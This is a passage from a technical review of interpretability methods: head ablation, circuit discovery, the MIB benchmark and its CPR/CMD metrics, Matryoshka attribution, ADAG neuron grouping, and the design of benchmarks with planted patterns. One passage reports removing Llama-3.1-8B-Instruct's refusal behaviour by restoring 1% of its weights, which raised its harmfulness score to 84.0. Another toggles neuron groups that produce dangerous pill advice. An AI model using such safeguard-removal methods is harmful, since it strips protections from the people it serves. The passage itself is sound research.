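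Raw activations have done well on related tasks. Klassert trained classifiers on the activations of four open models to predict whether whole programs would pass their tests. The best reached a ROC-AUC of 0.90, and more elaborate methods that used activations from many tokens brought no consistent gain. He left out attention weights, partly because the memory they need grows with the square of the number of tokens. His classifiers often did worse on a different kind of programming task, so researchers should also test the AP-MAE classifiers on code from other sources.

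*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) compares activations with prompt length, a much simpler measure, as predictors of whether Qwen3-4B's solutions to 444 programming problems would pass. The activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code, gave a ROC-AUC of 0.881, while prompt length alone gave 0.657. The activations still gave 0.842 after Di Cicco subtracted the part of each that a linear equation could predict from prompt length.

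Accuracy and ROC-AUC are different measures, but if the scores for right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal spread, a ROC-AUC of 0.657 corresponds to an accuracy of about 61% on balanced data, and 0.881 to about 80%. The accuracy of predictions from prompt length alone would then fall within AP-MAE's range. The tasks and models differ too much to rank the results, but the similar accuracies are a reason to include a simple predictor in the comparison. Every context had 256 tokens, so length can't explain AP-MAE's results, but other properties could, such as whether the correct identifier already occurs nearby.

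A flexible classifier can also learn regularities that have little to do with what the activations or clusters represent. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) mentions a safeguard called control tasks, in which researchers train the same classifier on arbitrary labels to see how much it can learn on its own.

LIME or SHAP scores for the Java tokens would not be a fair baseline. They could show that deleting a variable name changes one completion, but not whether a head produced squares in that run or in thousands of others.

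Katzy and colleagues used SHAP to explain their classifier. The features were the heads' cluster labels, and SHAP scored how much each one contributed to the classifier's prediction of whether StarCoder2 was right. As with the probes for GPT-2, a high score doesn't show that StarCoder2's own answer depends on the feature.

### Switching heads off

Katzy and colleagues tested whether the heads affect accuracy by setting the contributions of selected heads to zero. They ranked the heads by average SHAP value for each task and selected groups with the most positive, most negative and near-zero values. They compared each group with the same number of randomly chosen heads, from one head up to 800 where the model and ranking allowed it.

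Each test used 1,000 answers that StarCoder2 originally got right and 1,000 that it got wrong. The net gain is the number of wrong answers corrected minus the number of right answers that became wrong.

| | Line endings | String literals |
|---|---|---|
| Largest net gain | 271 (15B model) | 112 (3B model) |
| Heads removed when the 3B model collapsed | 400 positive or 200 negative | 200 positive or 100 negative |
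| Heads removed when the 7B model collapsed | About 400 of either | About 200 of either |

Removing a few heads with extreme SHAP values improved accuracy, but removing too many left every answer wrong. Accuracy declined gradually when random heads or heads with SHAP values near zero were removed. This is good evidence that the classifier identified heads that affect accuracy more than random heads.

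The paper reports an accuracy gain of up to 13.6%, which appears to be 271 divided by 2,000. The gain therefore applies to a test set in which half of the original answers were wrong, and it is the best result among many combinations of task, model and number of heads. Suppose removing the heads corrected 321 of the 1,000 wrong answers and made 50 of the 1,000 right ones wrong. If the model normally got 90% of line endings right, 1,000 answers would include 100 errors. At the same rates, removing those heads would correct about 32 of the errors but make 45 of the 900 right answers wrong, so accuracy would fall.

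The gain may have the same simple explanation as the classifier's success. If the right answer is always a line ending, removing heads could raise the score just by making the model end lines more often. Researchers could check this by testing the model at places where the line should continue.

### Matching the random heads

The random heads matched the selected ones only in number. Removing heads from early layers may do more damage than removing them from late ones, and removing a head that normally makes a large contribution has a larger effect than removing one that makes a small contribution. If the selected and random heads differ in layer or in the size of their contributions, the comparison partly reflects that difference.

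A stricter control would replace each selected head with a random head from the same layer that has a contribution of similar size, and repeat this many times. If 3 of 199 random sets changed accuracy at least as much as the selected heads, the p-value would be (3 + 1)/(199 + 1) = 0.02. If researchers choose the number of heads that gives the selected group its largest gain, they should choose the number for each random set in the same way. Otherwise the comparison favors the selected heads.

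Katzy and colleagues don't report controls of this kind. Their near-zero group also may not be neutral, because it can include heads whose patterns have large but opposite SHAP values that cancel in the signed mean. The labels "positive" and "negative" are unreliable for the same reason. Removing a few heads of either kind raised accuracy, whereas removing heads with positive averages should have lowered it from the start if those heads supported correct answers.

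Katzy and colleagues suggest instead that several circuits compete to produce the answer, so removing a few heads settles the competition, while removing too many destroys the last working circuit. They say this needs more research. The experiment did not identify any circuits, and setting many heads to zero can also disrupt a model by producing activations that don't normally occur. Replacing each head's output with its average would be a less disruptive test.

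### Separating the pattern from the head

Even with perfectly matched controls, removing a head would not show that its attention pattern contributes to errors. Katzy and colleagues removed the selected heads on every input, whichever pattern the heads showed, so their results measure the effect of the heads as a whole rather than the effect of the pattern on inputs where it occurs.

The shape of the attention also doesn't show what information a head passes on. In a text about a trip to Zambia, Luger and colleagues found a head that attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that position, and the later head responded to a country that didn't match. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. An image of the weights for the original text would show a bright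 spot, but not that it had to do with countries.

Researchers could start by removing one head at a time and comparing inputs with and without the pattern. Suppose removing a head corrects 10% of errors whether or not its attention grid contains squares. The head would then contribute to some errors, but the squares wouldn't help us identify which ones. If removing it corrected 30% of errors with squares and 2% without, the squares would at least help identify the inputs where the head causes errors. Those inputs may differ in other ways, so a further test would change only the head's attention weights on the same input.

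## Internal components shared across the prompts of a task

Katzy and colleagues started with patterns in attention and then asked which heads mattered. Researchers who look for a task circuit start instead with a task, such as adding two numbers, and claim that the model relies on the same components across the prompts that define the task.

### Finding a circuit for a whole task

One much-studied task is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Researchers pair each prompt with a counterfactual input that has a different right answer. For example, if Mary gives the apple, the answer becomes "John".

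1. For each pair, estimate how much the output would change if one component had the activity it has on the counterfactual input. Repeat this for every component.
2. Average each component's scores over all the pairs.
3. Rank the components and keep the top few per cent as the circuit.
4. On new pairs, give every component outside the circuit its counterfactual activity, and check whether the model still prefers the original answer.

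The output is usually the difference between two logits, which are the scores a model gives to tokens and then converts into probabilities. In the example, it is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

The components are often attention heads and MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. Researchers can also score finer units, such as the neurons inside an MLP block, or the connections between components, which they call edges. Testing each one separately takes a run of the model per component, so most methods use an estimate:

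score = (activation on the original − activation on the counterfactual) × gradient of the output

Attribution patching scores a component by multiplying the difference in its activation between the original and counterfactual inputs by the gradient. If the activation is 3 on the original and 1 on the counterfactual, and the gradient is 0.2, the score is 0.4. The method is called EAP when applied to edges. One variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. Another, relevance patching (RelP), changes the rules for computing the gradient.

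### A public benchmark for circuits

*MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, compares such methods on fixed tasks, models and input pairs. The four tasks for circuits are IOI, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice colour questions whose answers are in the prompt, and ARC, a set of school science questions with easy and challenging versions.

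The benchmark's published abstract gives five models, but *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists four: GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The fifth may be InterpBench, a model with a known circuit, which has its own column in the paper's results. The benchmark keeps only pairs of model and task in which the model gets at least 75% of the answers right. This leaves 12 pairs for the four ordinary models, if addition and subtraction count as separate tasks.

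Researchers can use the training data to find circuits, the validation data to adjust their methods, and a public test set to check them. For the official score, they upload their circuits for testing on a private test set that they can't see. The private IOI set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public training or test data. The private test sets range from 1,000 examples for IOI to 50 for the questions about colours.

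If m is the average logit difference, the faithfulness of a circuit is

f = [m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)] / [m(full model) − m(empty circuit)]

With an empty circuit, every component has its counterfactual activity, so the model favors the counterfactual answer. Suppose m is 4 for the full model, −4 for the empty circuit and 2 for a circuit with 5% of the edges. That circuit's faithfulness is 6/8 = 0.75. If the circuit's m were 6, its faithfulness would be 10/8 = 1.25, because it would favor the right answer more strongly than the full model does. This can happen when a circuit leaves out components that reduce m.

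Faithfulness depends on the size of the circuit, so the benchmark tests nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model, and combines the results into two scores. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share k of the model, they approximate

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

A higher integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is better, while the best integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is 0. A ranking with a faithfulness of 1 at every size has a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. A ranking with a faithfulness of 0 at the smaller half of the sizes and 2 at the larger half also has a CPR of 1, but its CMD is 1 because none of its circuits behaves like the full model. Arad and colleagues suggest using CPR to find components that help a model do well and CMD to explain the whole computation, so CMD is closer to what a faithful explanation needs.

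Both scores depend mostly on large circuits, because sizes below 10% of the model make up only a tenth of the range. Even a random ranking would get a CPR of about 0.25 if its faithfulness stayed near 0 until the circuit included half of the model and then rose linearly to 1. Its CMD would be about 0.75. Arad and colleagues report CMDs of 0.68 to 0.75 for random rankings.

The benchmark also favours methods that replace activity the same way the test does. On IOI with GPT-2, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 when it used counterfactual activity to find the circuit and 0.29 when it used mean activity. The test used counterfactual activity both times. *CircuitKIT* (2026) warns that changing how a test replaces activity can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. LIME had a similar advantage in tests that delete words.

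### The 2025 shared task

Three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits to a shared task at the 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues combined the edge scores of several methods in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*. Their hybrid version averaged the scores from three kinds of attribution patching with those from a slower method that learns which edges to remove.

Nikankin and colleagues noticed that an edge's score can be positive in one sample of prompts and negative in another. They resampled the training data and dropped edges whose sign was unstable, which addresses part of the problem with signed averages. Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths through the model instead of single edges.

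| | CPR: IOI, GPT-2 | CPR: IOI, Qwen | CPR: colours, Qwen | CMD: IOI, GPT-2 | CMD: IOI, Qwen | CMD: colours, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG (existing method) | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Hybrid of several methods | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Stable edges | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Whole paths | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.57 | – |

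The hybrid had the highest CPR in all three columns, but its team submitted results only for these pairings. The method based on stable edges covered nine of the 11 columns in the full results and often had the best CMD. However, it scored 0.45 on the colour questions with Llama, compared with 0.09 for EAP. Existing methods had already brought CMD on IOI close to 0, which left little room for improvement.

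A series of circuits has a CMD of at least its CPR minus 1, because the average distance from 1 is at least the distance of the average from 1. The hybrid's CPR of 2.43 on IOI with GPT-2 implies a CMD of at least 1.43, but its reported CMD is 0.03, so the two results must come from different circuits. A method can do well on both metrics by using different circuits for each, for example by ranking edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD.

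### Matryoshka attribution and the leaderboard

The leaderboard remained open after the shared task. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method ranked first in September 2026, with an average CPR of 5.6 across models and tasks. The runner-up had 1.95.

Their method learns the scores by training. At each step it does the following:

1. Choose a random budget k, the number of components to keep.
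2. Turn the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k.
3. Give each component a mixture of its original and counterfactual activity. A weight of 0.9 means 90% original.
4. Run the model and adjust the scores so that it prefers the original answer more strongly.

The weights come from adding the same constant to every score and applying the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). With four components that have scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2, and a budget of 2, the constant is 0 and the weights are 0.88, 0.73, 0.27 and 0.12. A larger budget raises every weight without changing their order, so one ranking gives circuits of all sizes, and each circuit contains all the smaller ones. Earlier methods of this kind had to train a separate set of weights for every size, which took about 50 times as much computation in Arora and colleagues' comparison.

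An average CPR of 5.6 also means that the circuits raise the preference for the right answer far beyond that of the full model. By the inequality above, their average CMD is at least 4.6, much worse than the roughly 0.75 of a random ranking. The circuits overshoot because the training maximises the logit difference that CPR measures. A different training objective might give circuits that match the full model better.

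*Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026) introduces a competing method and compares it with Matryoshka attribution on the public test data. It reports that, for circuits made of heads, MLP blocks and the input embedding, Matryoshka attribution's higher CPR came mostly from overshoot. The published totals imply an average CMD of 0.92 for Matryoshka attribution and 0.24 for the new method.

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that CPR rewards overshoot and gives too much weight to large circuits. They add a score called compactness, which measures how often a circuit ranks the right answer above the counterfactual one. It uses a logarithmic scale for circuit size to give small circuits more weight. On this score, their method beats an integrated-gradients baseline for some kinds of component and is slightly worse for others. The advantage is much smaller than on CPR, but it can't come from overshoot,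 because compactness counts each prompt only as right or wrong.

They also applied Matryoshka attribution to a model's weights, a test further removed from the benchmark. They used it to find the weights that make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuse harmful requests, and restored the 1% it selected to their values before instruction training. The model's harmfulness score on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, rose from 2.6 to 84.0, while its accuracy on maths problems fell only from 81.0% to 79.5%. Its score for following instructions fell from 74.7 to 71.7. When another attribution method chose the 1%, harmfulness rose less, to 59.5, and the score for following instructions fell further, to 47.5.

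### How much the circuits of single prompts overlap

A task circuit is supposed to describe what the model does on most prompts of the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this by finding a circuit for each prompt separately. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and 1,000 prompts from each of six tasks. Each prompt's circuit contains the K% of components with the highest scores on that prompt.

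The consensus circuit S_P for a task contains every component that appears in at least a fraction P of the circuits for its individual prompts. Reuse is the fraction of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the consensus circuit, averaged over the prompts.

| Prompt | Components in its circuit |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | A, B, D |
| 3 | A, B, E |
| 4 | A, C, F |

At P = 50%, the consensus circuit is {A, B, C}. It contains all three of prompt 1's components and two of the three in each other prompt, so reuse is (3 + 2 + 2 + 2)/12 = 75%. At P = 100%, only A remains and reuse is 33%.

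Li and Subramani found that heads and MLP blocks recurred across prompts far more than single neurons did. With K = 10% and P = 50%, median reuse for heads and MLP blocks was 88.6% with EAP-IG and 78.4% with RelP, compared with 3.9% and 4.5% for neurons. The figures for heads and MLP blocks are far above chance, because almost no component would appear in half of the circuits if each circuit were a random 10% of the components. When a component had to appear in every prompt's circuit, average reuse for heads and MLP blocks fell to 38.5% with EAP-IG.

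They also tested whether the model depends on the consensus circuit. They set the circuit's components to zero and compared the drop in accuracy on 200 other prompts with the drop from removing random components outside the circuit. The random set had the same number of heads and MLP blocks as the circuit, which makes it a stricter control than Katzy and colleagues' random heads, although its components could still come from different layers. For most tasks, removing the consensus circuit reduced accuracy more. The exceptions were Boolean logic and, for circuits made of neurons, IOI. A circuit can therefore recur on most prompts without being especially important for the task.

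### Damage to other tasks

A component may matter for addition only because it matters for everything. Li and Subramani therefore removed the consensus circuits of other tasks and calculated

specificity gap = drop in accuracy from removing the task's own circuit − average drop from removing the other tasks' circuits

If removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing one of the other five circuits lowers it by 58 points on average, the gap is 2 points. The table gives the average gaps next to the reuse figures.

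| | Heads and MLP blocks: EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks: RelP | Neurons: EAP-IG | Neurons: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

For heads and MLP blocks, removing another task's circuit did nearly as much damage as removing the task's own. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their task, but only a few of their neurons recurred across prompts. Sparse autoencoder features gave results similar to neurons in Gemma-2-2B, the one model tested.

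A gap near zero can also arise because removing either circuit breaks the model completely. If accuracy on addition falls to zero both times, the gap is zero even if the two circuits do different things. This could happen here because the circuits contain many MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks make up about 4% of the components but up to 41% of a circuit.

A further experiment partly answers this objection. Li and Subramani removed only the components that belonged to one task's circuit and not to another's. Removing the components exclusive to addition eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks, so some of them seem specific to addition. For each of the other five tasks, removing its exclusive components reduced accuracy on the other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more. Li and Subramani suggest that these components may be noise from the attribution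 method, or that they matter but cannot support the task alone.

In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads were in the circuits of all six tasks. One of the heads sent 7.9 times as much attention to the marker at the start of the text as to the rest of the prompt. Such components probably do general work that any task requires. Li and Subramani mention an earlier study in which two tasks shared 78% of the heads in their circuits. Researchers took such overlap as evidence of a shared algorithm, but they would first need to show that unrelated tasks don't share the same components.

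In Li and Subramani's experiments, the circuits depended more on the method than on the task. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of shared components by the number that appear in either. For heads and MLP blocks, the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Anyone who reports "the addition circuit" should therefore also report the method and the kind of component.

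### How one circuit can hide several mechanisms

MIB averages faithfulness over prompts before comparing the result with 1. For example, a model might solve 90 of 100 prompts with one mechanism and 10 with another, while the circuit contains only the first. The circuit's faithfulness might be 1.1 on the 90 prompts, because it lacks some components that oppose the right answer, and 0.1 on the other 10. The average is then (90 × 1.1 + 10 × 0.1)/100 = 1.0, so the circuit would add nothing to CMD at this size, even though it fails on a tenth of the prompts.

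A consensus circuit can also miss mechanisms. If a model uses one mechanism on 60% of prompts and another on 40%, the consensus circuit at P = 50% leaves out the components that belong only to the second. If three mechanisms each cover a third of the prompts, it leaves out all components except those they share. If two mechanisms each cover exactly half, it includes both, as if the model used them together.

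*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites some evidence of this, a study by Franco and colleagues in which the circuits for single IOI prompts fell into families. But differences between circuits don't always mean different mechanisms. In the paper's own experiments, which kept the task the same and changed only how common the words in the prompts were, discovery methods found circuits with different structures that implemented the same computation.

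The low reuse of neurons has two possible explanations. The model may solve different prompts in different ways, or it may take the same steps using neurons that respond to particular names and numbers. To tell these apart, researchers could group the prompts by their circuits, then test each group's circuit on the other groups' prompts. If the circuits work equally well on all the groups, the differences between them probably don't matter. Reporting faithfulness for each group, or its spread over prompts, would also show the kind of failure that the average of 1.0 hides.

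### Grouping and describing components

Even a faithful circuit is only a list of components. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, a paper from April with the same first author as *Matryoshka Attribution*, introduced a method that groups the neurons in a circuit and describes each group in words. It starts by using RelP to find the neurons that contribute to the model's answer on each prompt in a dataset. It then gives every neuron an attribution profile for each prompt, which has two parts:

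- input attribution, which is how much each token in the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation;
- output contribution, which is how much the neuron raised or lowered the logit of each likely next token.

Two neurons belong together if both parts of their profiles are similar. ADAG measures the similarity of each part by the cosine, which is 1 for profiles with the same proportions and negative for opposed ones. It replaces negative values with 0 and combines the two similarities with a harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b). If two neurons have an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1, their combined similarity is 0.18, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary average. This separates neurons that respond to the same word but have different effects. ADAG then averages the similarities over all prompts in which both neurons appear and clusters the neurons into a number of groups that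 researchers choose.

The main test uses a dataset called capitals, with questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Earlier manual studies found that models answer in two steps, recalling the state and then its capital. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ADAG sorted the neurons into 64 groups. Fewer than 0.1% of the pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10% or more for standard clustering methods. But the groups are not sharply separated. Their silhouette score was only 0.19, on a scale where scores near 0 mean neurons sit on the border between groups and scores near 1 mean the groups are distinct.

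### Testing ADAG's descriptions

To describe a group, ADAG gives one language model the group's average profile and has it propose descriptions. A second model gets only a description and the prompts, and predicts the profile. ADAG scores each description by the correlation between the predicted and actual values, and keeps the highest-scoring one. This resembles the simulatability test for explanations, except that the second model predicts values inside the model being explained rather than that model's answers.

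Arora and colleagues compared the language model's descriptions with a human expert's, using eight groups that people had put together by hand for the Dallas question. The average scores for input attribution were almost equal (0.774 for the language model and 0.779 for the expert). The language model scored higher for output contribution (0.812 against 0.648).

The comparison favours the language model, because it had 20 attempts at describing each group and only the highest-scoring one counted. Arora and colleagues found that going from 5 to 20 attempts raised the scores substantially. A fairer comparison would choose the best description on one set of prompts and score it on another. The result also applies only to the descriptions, because people made the groups.

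A better test of the groups is to switch them off. On the Dallas question, Llama answers "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. Without the group that ADAG labels "capital city first token", it answers "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%, as expected if the second step had failed. Without the group labelled "Dallas Texas", the probability of "Austin" falls to 52.7% and that of "Oklahoma" rises to 22.1%. Removing most of the other groups makes little difference.

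ADAG labels one group as suppressing southern capitals, but the label fits Austin and not Atlanta. Removing the group raises the probability of "Austin" to 98.4%. If the label were right, removing the group on a question whose answer is Atlanta would raise the probability of "Atlanta" too. Instead, that probability is 26.6%, lower than the roughly 34% seen when groups with little apparent effect are removed.

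Arora and colleagues also studied a prompt that sometimes makes the same Llama model give dangerous advice about taking pills. They used about 150 variants of the prompt and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. For some groups, they measured how strongly the group's attribution correlated with harmful answers across the variants, then switched the group off or doubled its activity on the original prompt. Without intervention, 28% of the answers were harmful.

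| ADAG's label | Correlation with harmful answers | Harmful answers with the group off | Harmful answers with the group doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| Medication safety deflection | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| Urgent medication reminders | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | +0.24 | 56% | 38% |

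For the first two groups, the interventions agree with the correlations. Switching off the next two eliminated harmful answers, although their negative correlations would suggest an increase. The label "medication safety deflection" fits the correlation but is misleading about the effect. Arora and colleagues suggest that "urgent medication reminders" is actually responsible for following instructions in general. Each percentage comes from 50 answers, so small differences such as 28% versus 38% may be due to chance, but the drops to 0% are not.

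Intervening on random groups of neurons would show how much of an effect comes from disturbing the model at all. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, include such a control for a different method, which groups a model's internal features by how they respond to a few related prompts. They tried to change Gemma-2-2B's answer for each of the 49 states other than Texas to "Austin" by suppressing the features for the original state and strengthening those for Texas.

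The automatic groups succeeded for 40 of the 49 states. Groups that people had made for Texas succeeded for 38, a difference too small to show which is better. Random features from the same layers succeeded for none, and the features with the most influence on the answer, chosen without regard to group, succeeded for at most 6. The comparison with people is only partial, because both conditions used automatic groups for the other 49 states, which had no human groups. The controls are better evidence, and they show that grouping features by meaning found something that ranking them by influence did not.

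### What a score for rankings can grade

MIB could grade only the first stage of ADAG, which finds the neurons. MIB takes only a list of components or a number for each one, so ADAG's groups and descriptions would not affect the score. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested RelP, the attribution method used in the first stage, on MIB's Llama tasks. RelP had the best CMD on three of the five tasks and the second best on the other two. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that benchmarks like MIB test whether a method locates the right components, but few test whether it explains what they do.

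The benchmark also defines the task in advance by supplying the prompts, the counterfactual inputs and the two answers whose logits it compares. This is fair to methods that rank components, because they all get the same information, but the benchmark can't evaluate a method that searches for unknown patterns. For example, on the question about Atlanta, Llama's most likely answer seems to be "Georgia", the state instead of its capital. Someone might discover that the model makes this mistake for a certain kind of city, but MIB would not score that discovery.

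Once someone has stated such a pattern, researchers could write pairs of questions, one with the relevant kind of city and one without, and use MIB's scores to compare methods for locating the components behind the mistake. The scores would measure how well each method locates a pattern that someone has already found.

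## How to build a fair benchmark

Unlike MIB, a benchmark for pattern explanations would have to test whether a method can find a pattern, describe it and estimate its effect. The design proposed below combines parts of existing work. Researchers have tried most of these parts separately, often on classifiers or image models.

1. Fix the scope and the form of a claim.
2. Plant patterns that differ in prevalence, strength and type.
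3. Intervene on the inputs to confirm that the models learned the patterns.
4. Add models with no planted patterns.
5. Give every method the same inputs, queries and access to the models.
6. Score the claims on inputs that no method has seen.

Suppose the scope is one company's English-language support requests from last spring. The organisers fine-tune copies of the company's assistant to behave oddly on some of these requests, then check which patterns each method finds.

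### Claims that a program can check

Each claim would contain a true-or-false test b(x) in code, the affected output, the direction and size of the effect, and a sentence describing the pattern. For example, b(x) could be 1 if a request names a sum of money, and the claim could be that this shortens the answer by 40 words. The patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava tested already had most of these parts, so the main addition is the predicted effect. For patterns that code can't express, such as sarcasm, the test could be a yes-or-no question that the same language model answers for every method.

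A benchmark that graded only the description in words would be too easy to pass. In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) tested descriptions of more than 2,000 functions. They had set the functions' rules themselves, so they knew the right answers. The functions do arithmetic, change strings of letters, or perform word tasks that a language model carries out on instruction. For example, one returns the capital of a country but gives "undefined" for countries in South America. The method being tested usually runs a function on inputs it chooses, then describes the function in words and, for numbers and strings, also in code.

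FIND grades code by comparing its outputs with the function's on test inputs. It grades a verbal description by having a language model pick which of three input-output pairs fits the description, where one pair comes from the right function and two come from others. On string functions, GPT-4's descriptions scored 0.82, but its code scored only 0.23. Schwettmann and colleagues explain that the test for descriptions is more forgiving of vague or slightly wrong answers. Suppose a function moves the last letter of a word one place along the alphabet and then reverses the word, so "apple" becomes "flppa". The description "reverses the word" would still fit "flppa" better than "APPLE" or "bpple", but code that only reversed the word would output "elppa" and fail.

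Exceptions are easy to miss in the same way. For functions such as the one about capitals, two of the ten test items cover the exception, so a description that omits it can still score eight out of ten.

FIND tests whether a method can describe a function it is given, not whether it can find a pattern among thousands of ordinary inputs. Most of the functions are rules that researchers wrote rather than behaviour that a model learned from data.

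### Planting patterns of different kinds

The ranking of explanation methods can depend on how researchers define the right answer, even when they planted the pattern themselves. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained an image classifier on pictures where every bird was in front of a sky and every dog was in front of a bamboo forest. They then checked whether 15 attribution methods highlighted the background, comparing the highlights with two versions of the right answer on a scale where 1 means identical. The strict version puts all the weight on the background. The relaxed version adjusts these weights using the scores the method gives the same background without an animal. Two methods came first and second on the relaxed version (0.98 and 0.89) but last on the strict one (both below 0.08).

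These tests check whether single-image highlights fall on a known artefact, but not whether anyone can use the highlights to state a pattern. In a study with 54 participants, people who saw the highlights did not clearly reject the model that relied on the background.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted three types of pattern in classifiers of film reviews and toxic comments. In the simplest, a made-up token determines the label. In the second, the token determines the label only if another token is also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determines the label. For the last two types, they also added one of the tokens to some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that the model couldn't rely on that token alone.

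Each method's score was the share of the planted tokens that it ranked at the top. LIME was tested on BERT using 3,000 altered versions of each text.

| Planted pattern | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Token in context | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Ordered pair | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

A benchmark with only single tokens would have made LIME look almost perfect. The type of model matters too, since scores based on gradient size found nearly all the planted tokens in BERT but often only about half in an older kind of network. Even a perfect score on ordered pairs wouldn't show that the order matters.

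In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained models that write free text and varied how much of the training data contained a misleading pattern. In one of their nine training sets, correct answers included a date that had nothing to do with the question. They fine-tuned Llama models of three sizes with three training methods, and the pattern affected either 10% or 90% of the examples, which gave 9 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 162 models. They measured the models' accuracy but did not test any explanation methods. Accuracy often fell when the pattern affected 90% of the examples, but sometimes it barely changed or rose. So neither the share of affected examples nor accuracy reliably shows how much a model relies on the pattern.

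The proposed benchmark would plant 20 patterns, four in each of five models, with prevalences from 2% to 40% and both weak and strong effects. The patterns would include single words, structural properties such as the position of the question, relations between parts of a request, and rules with exceptions. The organisers should vary prevalence, strength and type independently. If all the rare patterns were also relational, nobody could tell whether rarity or relational form made them hard to find.

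### Checking what the models learned

Bastings and colleagues ran two checks on texts to which they had added the pattern. A model trained with the pattern should be right almost every time, and a model trained without it should do no better than chance. The models trained with the pattern got at least 99.7% right, and the others got 50%.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measured more directly how much a model relied on a planted signal, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray. They took images that lacked the signal and that the model did not assign to the class associated with it. They then added the signal and scored the model by the fraction of images it switched to that class, so switching on 176 of 200 images would give a score of 0.88. They treated a model as relying on the signal if it scored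 above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

A benchmark with weak patterns can't discard every model between these thresholds. It should record the measured effect instead, and compare it with the original model's:

added effect = effect in the fine-tuned model − effect in the original model

Suppose naming a sum of money shortens the fine-tuned assistant's answers by 45 words and the original's by 5. The 40-word difference shows that the planting worked. The organisers should still score claims against 45, because the methods examine the fine-tuned assistant, and 45 words is the full effect in that model.

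Benchmark builders should also test inputs just outside the intended pattern. A model trained to give short answers to requests that name a sum of money may also give short answers to requests that contain a phone number. In that case, the trigger it learned is "contains a number", and a method that reports this should get full credit. Finally, benchmark builders should count how often the pattern occurs within the scope, to avoid the problem that Kempf and colleagues had with Gemma.

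### Models without planted patterns

A method can appear to find a planted pattern that the model doesn't use. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues added a tag to images and compared each method's highlights with a map that marks only the tag. On dog photographs, the highlights of Integrated Gradients had a similarity of 0.79 to this map for a model that relied on the tag, and 0.77 for a model that ignored it. Some of the similarity may come from areas that are blank in both maps, but with such a small difference, the highlights were little help in telling which model used the tag, and the method would have seemed to work if only the first model had been tested.

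*GridVQA-X* (Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues, 2026) compares two models of identical design that answer questions about coloured shapes, such as how many red squares are to the left of a blue circle. In one model's training data, all the red squares were in the position the question asked about, so the model could answer by counting them. The other model's data included red squares elsewhere, so it had to check positions. Widely used explanation methods failed to tell the two models apart. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations of models with and without a misleading signal, but reaches more favourable conclusions about some methods.

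In the proposed benchmark, each model with planted patterns would have a twin, fine-tuned the same amount on the same requests but with the odd answers assigned at random. A method then couldn't succeed just by detecting that a model had been fine-tuned. The organisers would not reveal which models were twins, and would count the false claims each method produced about them. No trained model is free of patterns, so a claim about a twin should count as false only if it also fails an intervention test.

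### The same inputs, queries and access

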